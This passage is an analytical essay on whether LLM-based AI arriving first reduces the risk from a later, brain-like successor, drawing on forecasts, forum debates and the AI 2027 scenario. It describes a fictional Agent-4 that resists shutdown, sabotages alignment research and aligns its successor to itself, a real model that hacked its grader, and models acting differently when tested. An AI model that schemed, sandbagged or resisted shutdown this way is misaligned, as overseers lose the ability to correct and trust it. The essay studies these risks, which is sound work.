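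| Everything after deep learning | 3 in 16 years | 43% |

Alexander's 25% falls in the middle of this range. The 43% includes the training method behind chatbots and the long written reasoning of recent models, which improved LLMs instead of replacing them. If research continues at its historical pace, 12% is probably the fairer figure for a rival paradigm.

The list also leaves out advances in other branches of AI, because it contains only the ancestors of LLMs. People recognise landmarks late, so the next one may already have been published in an obscure paper. On the other hand, the next advance as big as the transformer might not lead to superintelligence. If only half of such advances would, the 25% falls to about 13%.

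Alexander thinks discoveries will come faster than the rule predicts, because the number of researchers is growing and AI will add to it. The effect could be large. In the race model where the rival's research pace doubles every two years, the next three years contain 5.3 years of research at today's pace. If the field averaged half of today's pace over the last nine years, those years contain only 4.5. Applying the rule to these amounts of research instead of calendar time gives a 54% chance of a new advance within three years. If LLMs are the reason research is speeding up, making LLM progress 1.5 times faster raises that chance to 62%, which is the kind of effect the acceleration objection describes.

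Other people give lower estimates. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that brain-like AGI was probably 5 to 25 years away, though he didn't rule out a longer or shorter wait. The commenter who estimated the cost of a human lifetime of computing put the chance of AGI within a decade at about 20% if the current wave of progress fizzles out, compared with the 53% that Alexander's rule gives for another advance like the transformer. The commenter's main reason for not going lower was that researchers can now afford many experiments that each use about a human lifetime of computing.

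Alexander agrees with Byrnes that a discovery wouldn't take long to exploit, but for a different reason. The transformer appeared five years before ChatGPT, and he says developers spent most of that time scaling up. Developers have now built the data centres, so a company willing to bet on a new paradigm in 2030 could immediately train a model the size of a human brain. Byrnes doesn't think the company would need those data centres.

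### How long language models will take

Forecast dates for superintelligence have moved earlier this autumn, but they still differ by more than a decade. Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in November forecast that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI to improve much faster within the next year or two as it automates AI research, which could soon lead to billions of agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything. A former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute told Reed (2026) in June that he expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years.

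Two weeks after publishing the new forecast, Patel (2026) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and expects superintelligence soon afterwards. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI improving its own software will lead to extreme superintelligence within three years. His median date for full automation is 2040.

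Kokotajlo and Erdil mainly disagree about whether AI can keep improving itself with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Kokotajlo expects better AI to use those resources more and more efficiently. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that this would go on for long. If Erdil is right that chips and data limit LLMs, and Byrnes is right that a brain-like system needs little of either, that system has a large advantage over LLMs.

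The table combines these dates with Alexander's rule for an advance as big as the transformer. It shows the chance that somebody discovers a new paradigm early enough to finish it before LLMs reach superintelligence, depending on how long the work after the discovery takes.

| LLMs reach superintelligence in | No further work | Two more years | Five more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
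| 2030 | 31% | 18% | 0% |
| 2040 | 61% | 57% | 50% |

If LLMs reach superintelligence in 2030, the disagreement between Byrnes and Greenblatt matters a great deal, because a rival paradigm that needed five years after its discovery would have no chance of getting there first. If LLMs take until 2040, the rival's chance is at least 50% in every column. These figures are rough. Assuming that the next big advance leads to superintelligence makes them too high, and ignoring any help from LLMs makes them too low.

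People also tend to remember a forecaster's most likely year instead of the whole forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 was their most likely year at publication, but that their medians were somewhat later. A rival paradigm has a better chance than the headline date suggests, because it may have until those later years to develop.

### When a system stops being a language model

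These dates may be forecasts for AI that differs from today's LLMs. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo expects faster research to remove many current limitations, such as models' need for so much data, and to produce AI that learns quickly from all kinds of experience. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. If automated researchers fix this with a new learning method, the first superintelligence could be only partly an LLM.

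Greenblatt expects an early brain-like algorithm to be weak by itself, so developers would combine it with an LLM or train it on a large amount of human text to get useful results sooner. He thinks this would make progress more gradual.

Byrnes doubts that imitating human data would help. Suppose Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand. She will probably ask him what he means. Byrnes thinks it would interfere with her learning if a device in her brain made her repeat Bob's words in similar situations, as an LLM does after training on them. Predicting what Bob would say is useful to her, but she can do that without copying him. Greenblatt replied that people do learn by imitation, and that developers only need to find some way to use human data, even if the brain's algorithm doesn't use it that way.

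In principle, developers could classify a mixture by removing one part at a time. It would be LLM-based if it could still perform most of its tasks without the new learning method, and it would belong to the rival paradigm if it could still perform most of them without the LLM. Many mixtures would probably fail both tests, because neither part could do much alone. The classification could also change over time. A system that started with an LLM's knowledge and then learned from its own experience for a year might owe most of its abilities to that experience.

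The LLM-first argument depends more on whether the system keeps the properties that made LLMs look safe: readable reasoning, human-like behaviour and training that doesn't reward long-term planning. The table gives a rough judgement of what would happen to these properties in four mixtures.

| Mixture | Readable reasoning | Human-like behaviour | No reward for long-term planning |
|---|---|---|---|
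| An LLM that keeps written notes on what it learns | Mostly survives | Mostly survives | Survives if nobody adds such a reward |
| An LLM that keeps adjusting its weights as it works | Survives only in part, because the new knowledge is in the weights | May fade as it learns from results instead of people | Depends on what the adjustments reward |
| A brain-like learner that starts with human text | Probably doesn't survive | May fade with experience | Doesn't survive if it then learns from long-term reward |
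| A brain-like planner that consults an LLM | Survives only in its questions to the LLM | Doesn't survive | Doesn't survive |

A brain-like planner that consults an LLM could be the most misleading of these, because it would talk like an LLM. It could ask the LLM what a decent person would do and get a good answer. But like Alice, it could use the answer to predict how people will react without wanting to behave that way itself. Its goals would come from its reward function, and the LLM would only make it better at dealing with people.

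An LLM that keeps adjusting its weights is a more likely next step, since companies would like their models to learn on the job. But training a model on its own unfiltered output teaches it nothing new, because the output already matches its predictions. The model could instead think about a problem, write up its conclusions and train only on those. In his March 2026 essay *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes accepts that this might work a little, but he expects the model to learn its own mistakes, build on them and gradually get worse. Developers could avoid some of the mistakes by keeping only conclusions that an experiment or a proof checker had confirmed. But the model would then be learning from what works instead of from what people write, and Byrnes expects that change to make AI ruthless.

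Continual learning would also make safety tests go out of date. Byrnes notes in *Foom & Doom 1* that a system that keeps learning might not understand something when its developers test it, and then work it out later. A company can test an ordinary LLM before release and know that its weights will stay the same. If the system kept learning, the company would have to repeat the tests while people were using it and decide how much it could learn between tests.

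Mixtures also change what it means for a rival to overtake LLMs. A company that discovered a better learning method could add the method to its best LLM within weeks, and the mixture would start with everything the LLM already knew. The company might still call the mixture a language model, and further progress in LLMs would make it more capable, even if the new learning method had removed the reasons for thinking it safe.

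## Whether it helps if a language-model system arrives first and then builds a different successor

An LLM-based system could arrive first with its safety properties intact and then design a successor that learns in some other way. Since it would be better than people at AI research, it might do so within months. The dangerous paradigm would then still arrive, and the head start would have helped only if the LLM-based system used it to make the successor safer or to stop anyone from building it.

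### Aligned systems with unaligned successors

A system is aligned if it has the goals its makers intended. In forum discussions around 2023, one commenter thought the first LLM-based AGI probably would be aligned, at least well enough not to cause extinction, because LLM characters imitate people. But the commenter thought this had almost no bearing on whatever AI it would go on to build. A kind person may have no idea how to program kindness, and the same could be true of an LLM-based system. The commenter compared LLMs' contribution to solving alignment with dodging a brick while cooking soup, which keeps the cook alive but doesn't make the soup.

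Someone replied that people would presumably build LLM-based AGI because it was safe and that, being safe, it would avoid building unsafe AI. The commenter didn't think safety had much to do with why people would build it. In the commenter's view, LLMs are ahead because they learn human abilities from text instead of reinventing them. That helps them reach human level but is much less useful for going further, and a system looking for a better design would have no particular reason to find a safe one.

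The commenter also saw no sign that LLM-based systems would be much better able than people to delay dangerous research until somebody knew how to make it safe. Companies race each other today despite the danger, and systems working for them would face the same competition. The systems' one advantage would be thinking faster than people, which might let them set up reliable controls before a successor appeared, though the commenter gave this only a vague chance of working. If it failed, having an LLM-based system first might not postpone the catastrophe much, because software research moves faster than anything in the physical world.

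In a later discussion, another writer compared the optimistic plan to a proof by induction: the first AGI has to be aligned, and each system has to be able to build and align the next. The writer thought the first condition might not be hard to meet if AGI were only slightly more capable than current models, but considered such a small difference unlikely. The writer also argued that some system in the chain would be able to build its successor but not align it, because capability is much easier to check than alignment. Anyone can ask a superintelligence to make a trillion dollars and see whether it does, but a well-behaved answer to a safety question could come from an aligned system or from one that lies well.

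Small chances of failure add up over a chain like this. If every system has a 95% chance of aligning the next one, ten handovers in a row succeed with probability

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Keeping the total above 90% would require about 99% at each handover. If overseers caught half of the failures and the developers tried again each time, the total would rise only from 60% to 77%. These figures are based on every handover being equally hard, but the writer expected later ones to be harder.

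### The succession in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a detailed scenario in which AI systems at a fictional company, OpenBrain, do more and more of the work of designing their own replacements.

Agent-3 appears in March 2027. It starts out as an LLM, but OpenBrain lets it reason in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that it passes to itself between steps. These can carry more than a thousand times as much information as a word fragment, but people can't read them. In the scenario, people therefore lose one of the main reasons for trusting LLMs before anyone changes paradigm. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the story would be considerably more optimistic if the systems that automate AI research still reasoned in mostly honest English.

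Agent-3's training has taught it to produce work that looks good to OpenBrain, though it isn't plotting against anybody. A real model did something similar in 2025, when OpenAI researchers caught it hacking its grading system, partly because it had written "let's hack" in its reasoning. Copies of Agent-3 try fairly sincerely to align Agent-4 with the company's written rules, but they fail for much the same reasons as the human staff. They can't tell well enough whether a method has worked, and the people in charge won't give up much performance for safety.

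By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are running at about 50 times human speed. Agent-4's goals are to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. Its next task is to design Agent-5, which it plans to align with itself. Agent-5 is "arguably a completely new paradigm", though it still uses neural networks. Agent-4 holds back on research that would let somebody replace it with their own system, and on the small part of alignment research that might expose it.

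A system's refusal to build a replacement is weak evidence that it is safe, because a misaligned system also has reason to avoid building a successor it can't control. It would have to solve the alignment problem to make a successor serve its own goals.

Agent-3 then notices that adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage them. Other tests also give worrying results, but none is conclusive, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. A committee of executives and officials has to decide what to do, and the scenario has two endings.

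"AI 2027" describes two possible endings for a fictional AI company, OpenBrain. In one, the company's oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using its model Agent-4, which finishes building Agent-5 by November. People soon lose any realistic chance of staying in control. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Investigators question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them contradicting each other and shut the model down. OpenBrain goes back to a model that reasons in English and speeds up research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. The company loses its lead for a while, but researchers can read the new model's reasoning and use the model to develop an aligned successor. Later systems are opaque to people again, but each is transparent to the one before it.

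The scenario is fiction, so it can't show how likely either ending is. But both endings begin with the same AI systems and the same warning, and only two committee members would have to switch sides to change the outcome. It helps that Agent-3 arrives before Agent-4 because Agent-3 provides that warning, but this doesn't help if the committee ignores it.

### Solving the successor's alignment

In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 fails to align its successor, but a better system might succeed. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* begins its case for optimism with the possibility that people create a robustly aligned AI that can take over from human researchers and deal with the remaining alignment problems. People would then only have to align a system good enough to continue the work, rather than a superintelligence.

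The essay responds to a book that argues for near-certain doom, and it grants that the book's argument isn't completely false. Training can't reward an AI for turning down an option that never comes up in training, such as replacing people with puppets that are easier to please. An AI could follow instructions for years and then behave very differently once it had new options. Designing a successor is one such option, because no current model has been able to choose the goals of something far more powerful than itself.

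A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* defended a more gradual route to AGI. The commenter agreed with Byrnes that LLMs would become AGI only through much more reinforcement learning and continual learning, and that these would erode what makes LLMs safe. But the commenter expected developers to add them step by step, giving researchers a series of partly dangerous systems to study. The last step would still be frightening, and the finished system would soon discover more efficient ways to build superintelligence. If developers had made that system competent and benevolent, however, it would handle the discovery better than humanity could.

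A language-model system that arrives first would need to be competent enough to build its successor well. In the forum discussion *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the plan's authors says that AI systems might become good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all the remaining problems, and that people should mostly be handing over to them by then. The author agrees that this competence may be very difficult to achieve and may not come by default, and wishes the team had thought about it more carefully. Current models don't inspire much confidence, because they preferred their own output to better human work in Epoch AI's tests. A system with that habit would be a poor judge of whether its own successor was safe.

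Byrnes's deeper objection is that an LLM-based system may not keep its human-like values while it works. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he imagines sealing some AI systems in a box and opening it much later to find as much intellectual progress as human civilisation has made over the centuries. To make that progress, the systems would need some way to select which new ideas and plans to keep. Byrnes argues that this selection would have to depend on consequences, and that centuries of thinking would dilute the influence of human text.

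An aligned system could finish its successor long before that, so the argument is weaker for a short handover. But centuries of subjective time can pass in little calendar time. In the *AI 2027* ending where OpenBrain keeps going, Agent-5's copies experience a subjective century in six months.

### Enforcing a delay

Even a perfectly aligned system would need a way to stop other people from building dangerous ones. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that if nobody stops the spread of AGI that does what its owners want and can improve itself, the number of such systems will grow until one causes a disaster. According to the essay, the people who control the first one may lack the nerve to impose a worldwide ban on building others, even after their own AI has explained the danger. A government would be more likely to try, but the attempt could escalate to nuclear war.

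People could also set up the delay themselves before any superintelligence exists, as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" that would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

The plan fits LLMs better than it fits brain-like AGI. Its rules mostly govern what companies may do with giant computing clusters, and it requires them to publish their research. One reader objected that researchers who can share everything might find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to reach superintelligence on modest hardware. The reader cited Byrnes's view that tens of thousands of groups could use such a discovery, and wanted penalties for spreading new knowledge. A defender of the plan replied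 that it does try to slow algorithmic progress, because companies that have to publish a discovery can't profit much from it and so have less incentive to look for one. The plan steers them towards improving their models with more computing power instead.

Publication probably would weaken the incentive for a large company, but it would do little about a university group that wants to publish anyway. If Byrnes is right that ten data-centre GPUs are enough, inspectors could watch every large cluster and still miss the system that mattered. An LLM-based superintelligence might monitor small groups much better than inspectors could, but somebody would have to give it that power, which is dangerous unless it really is aligned.

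### Refusing to help

An LLM-based system could decline to design something that might replace it or escape human control, but today's models show no general reluctance to help build stronger AI. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research under supervision, and Anthropic asks each new model to make training code run faster. A model that usually refused such work would be of little use to the company.

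It is harder to find out whether a model would object in a real dangerous case, because models often recognise tests. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, frequently recognised that it was being evaluated and became very careful. A refusal in a test could therefore be weak evidence that a model would refuse a real request from a company.

Models can at least point out problems. But the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations responded to their AI reviewers' criticisms with caveats. If a company's models treated safety warnings the same way, the company could document the risks well and still build the same successor.

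Developers also have good reason not to want a model that can veto their decisions, because they would need to overrule it if its values or judgement were wrong. A model that warns its developers and leaves the choice to them is easier to correct, but it would not stop developers who have decided to go ahead. One ending of *AI 2027* depends on such a decision. Refusal by one model also may not be enough, since a developer could use another company's model or retrain an open-weight one to comply.

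### Byrnes's two replies

Byrnes first replies that it hardly matters for his work whether people or LLM-based systems discover the next paradigm. In the forum discussion *Can you expand your argument why LLM will not reach AGI?*, someone told him that superintelligence would require a billion copies of Ilya Sutskever. Byrnes asked what the copies would do, and said that if they would invent a better paradigm, "we have less disagreement than it might seem".

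A brain-like system with a badly chosen reward function would be just as ruthless if an LLM had written its code. However, Byrnes says he isn't that confident and would feel bad about drawing people away from the already tiny group preparing for LLMs to reach AGI, so he isn't telling everyone else to ignore LLMs.

This reply is right about the successor but leaves out who would be around to deal with it. A commenter argued to Byrnes that if advanced LLMs invent ruthless reinforcement learning agents, the world will by then have relatively harmless and very powerful LLMs that can work on making those agents safe. Byrnes answered that people are already very powerful intelligences who could do this work, and they are overwhelmingly uninterested. He guessed that perhaps 1,000 times as much money and effort goes into making reinforcement learning agents more powerful as into making them safe.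 He saw no reason for this to change when LLMs do the research.

Suppose a dangerous agent requires 100,000 person-years of capability research, and capability researchers outnumber safety researchers 1,000 to 1. Safety researchers will have done 100 person-years of work by the time the agent is ready. If LLMs make both kinds of research 50 times faster, the agent arrives 50 times sooner, and safety researchers will still have done only the equivalent of 100 person-years of work. Automated labour increases the amount of safety work done before the agent arrives only if it changes the ratio or speeds up safety research more than capability research.

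Building a language-model system first could increase the share of AI research devoted to safety, because LLM agents don't need to find a subject interesting to work on it. Persuading 1,000 scientists to change careers takes years, but a government or charity could assign 1,000 agents to safety in an afternoon if it could pay for them. Companies could do the same with a fraction of the agents they already run. In *AI 2027*, 1% of Agent-4's copies would amount to 3,000 researchers working at 50 times human speed, or 150,000 person-years of work each year. But nobody should trust a system like Agent-4 with safety research, and people would have to check results that arrive far faster than they can read them.

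Byrnes says that if people have ideas for making a world full of LLMs wiser than today's world, he endorses the goal and wishes them luck. But he objects to assuming that this will happen automatically.

### Planning tools for later agents

LLM progress could make a later agent more dangerous even if it did nothing to speed up the agent's invention. A forum post from before mid-2024 pointed out that people once expected the first goal-seeking AI systems to be poor planners. For a while, such an agent would have had about as much influence as an ordinary person who wasn't very good at planning, and everyone could have learned from its mistakes. If LLMs that are excellent at planning and forecasting already exist, the agent can consult them from the start. The writer called this a planning overhang, by analogy with a hardware overhang, in which a new algorithm becomes powerful at once because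 plenty of chips are already available to run it.

The post adds that people and agents don't benefit equally from better LLMs. Raising an LLM's planning from slightly below human level to human level adds little for people, but it helps an agent that plans badly a great deal. Some safety research has the same effect. A method for seeing inside LLMs that made them hallucinate less would also make them better tools for a hostile agent, unless researchers could use the method on the agent too.

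The writer considered banning agents but thought people would build them anyway, and so suggested possibly speeding up goal-seeking agents and slowing down LLM planners, so that the agents arrive while their tools are still weak. This reverses the LLM-first argument. It is less convincing now because LLMs themselves work as agents, which blurs the choice between an agent and a tool, and because much of the overhang already exists. Hurrying the more dangerous paradigm would also give up whatever protection a safe LLM-based system could provide.

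LLMs could still help a brain-like system while it was learning about the world. It could ask one how to raise money, write malware or win somebody's trust. Companies could detect and refuse some of these requests, but the best open-weight models are only about three months behind the best closed ones, and nobody can cut off an agent that runs its own copy. The system wouldn't need this help once it was far better than any LLM, so the help would matter most in its early months, when people would also have the best chance of stopping it.

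People can use the same LLMs for defence, to look for security holes or watch for suspicious behaviour. LLMs that plan better than any human would be new to both sides, so the agent's advantage should shrink as LLMs improve beyond human level. Whether it disappears depends on whether defenders use these LLMs.

### When arriving first is worth something

Let $a$ be the risk of catastrophe from the LLM-based system itself, and $r$ the risk from a successor of a different kind if people have to deal with it alone. Suppose the LLM-based system, if it is safe, removes a share $f$ of the successor's risk, by aligning it or by preventing anyone from building it. The total risk is then

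$$a + (1-a)\,r\,(1-f)$$

In the earlier illustrative figures, $a$ is 1% and $r$ is 10%. If the rival arrived first and a safe rival could handle whatever came later, the total risk would be 10%. The table shows the total risk if the LLM-based system arrives first. Its last column assumes that a push on LLMs has also shortened the time to prepare, which raises the successor's risk to 12%.

| Share of the successor's risk removed | Successor's risk 10% | Successor's risk 12% |
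|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 12.9% |
| A quarter | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| Half | 6.0% | 6.9% |
| Nine-tenths | 2.0% | 2.2% |

An LLM-based system that does nothing to reduce its successor's risk makes matters slightly worse, because people have to survive two dangerous systems in a row. To break even, an LLM-based system has to remove about 9% of the successor's risk, or 24% if pushing LLMs ahead has reduced the time to prepare. For someone who puts the successor's risk at 90%, removing a tenth of a percent of that risk is enough to justify letting LLMs go first, provided the push doesn't reduce preparation time.

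A large $f$ requires an LLM-based system that stays aligned while it learns and is competent enough to judge a successor it can't fully test. Its owners must put much of its labour into safety and be willing to act on bad news. If the system can't solve the successor's alignment quickly, somebody also has to hold back everyone else, including small groups with a few GPUs if brain-like AGI turns out to need little compute.

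Time matters as much as any of these. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 follows Agent-4 by about two months. At 50 times human speed, each copy of Agent-4 could do roughly eight years of thinking in that time, which might be enough for an aligned system to make real progress, but the people checking its work would still have only two months. A lead of several years, or an enforced delay as long as the one the AI Futures Project proposes, would let them test the results on weaker systems before anyone switched on the successor.
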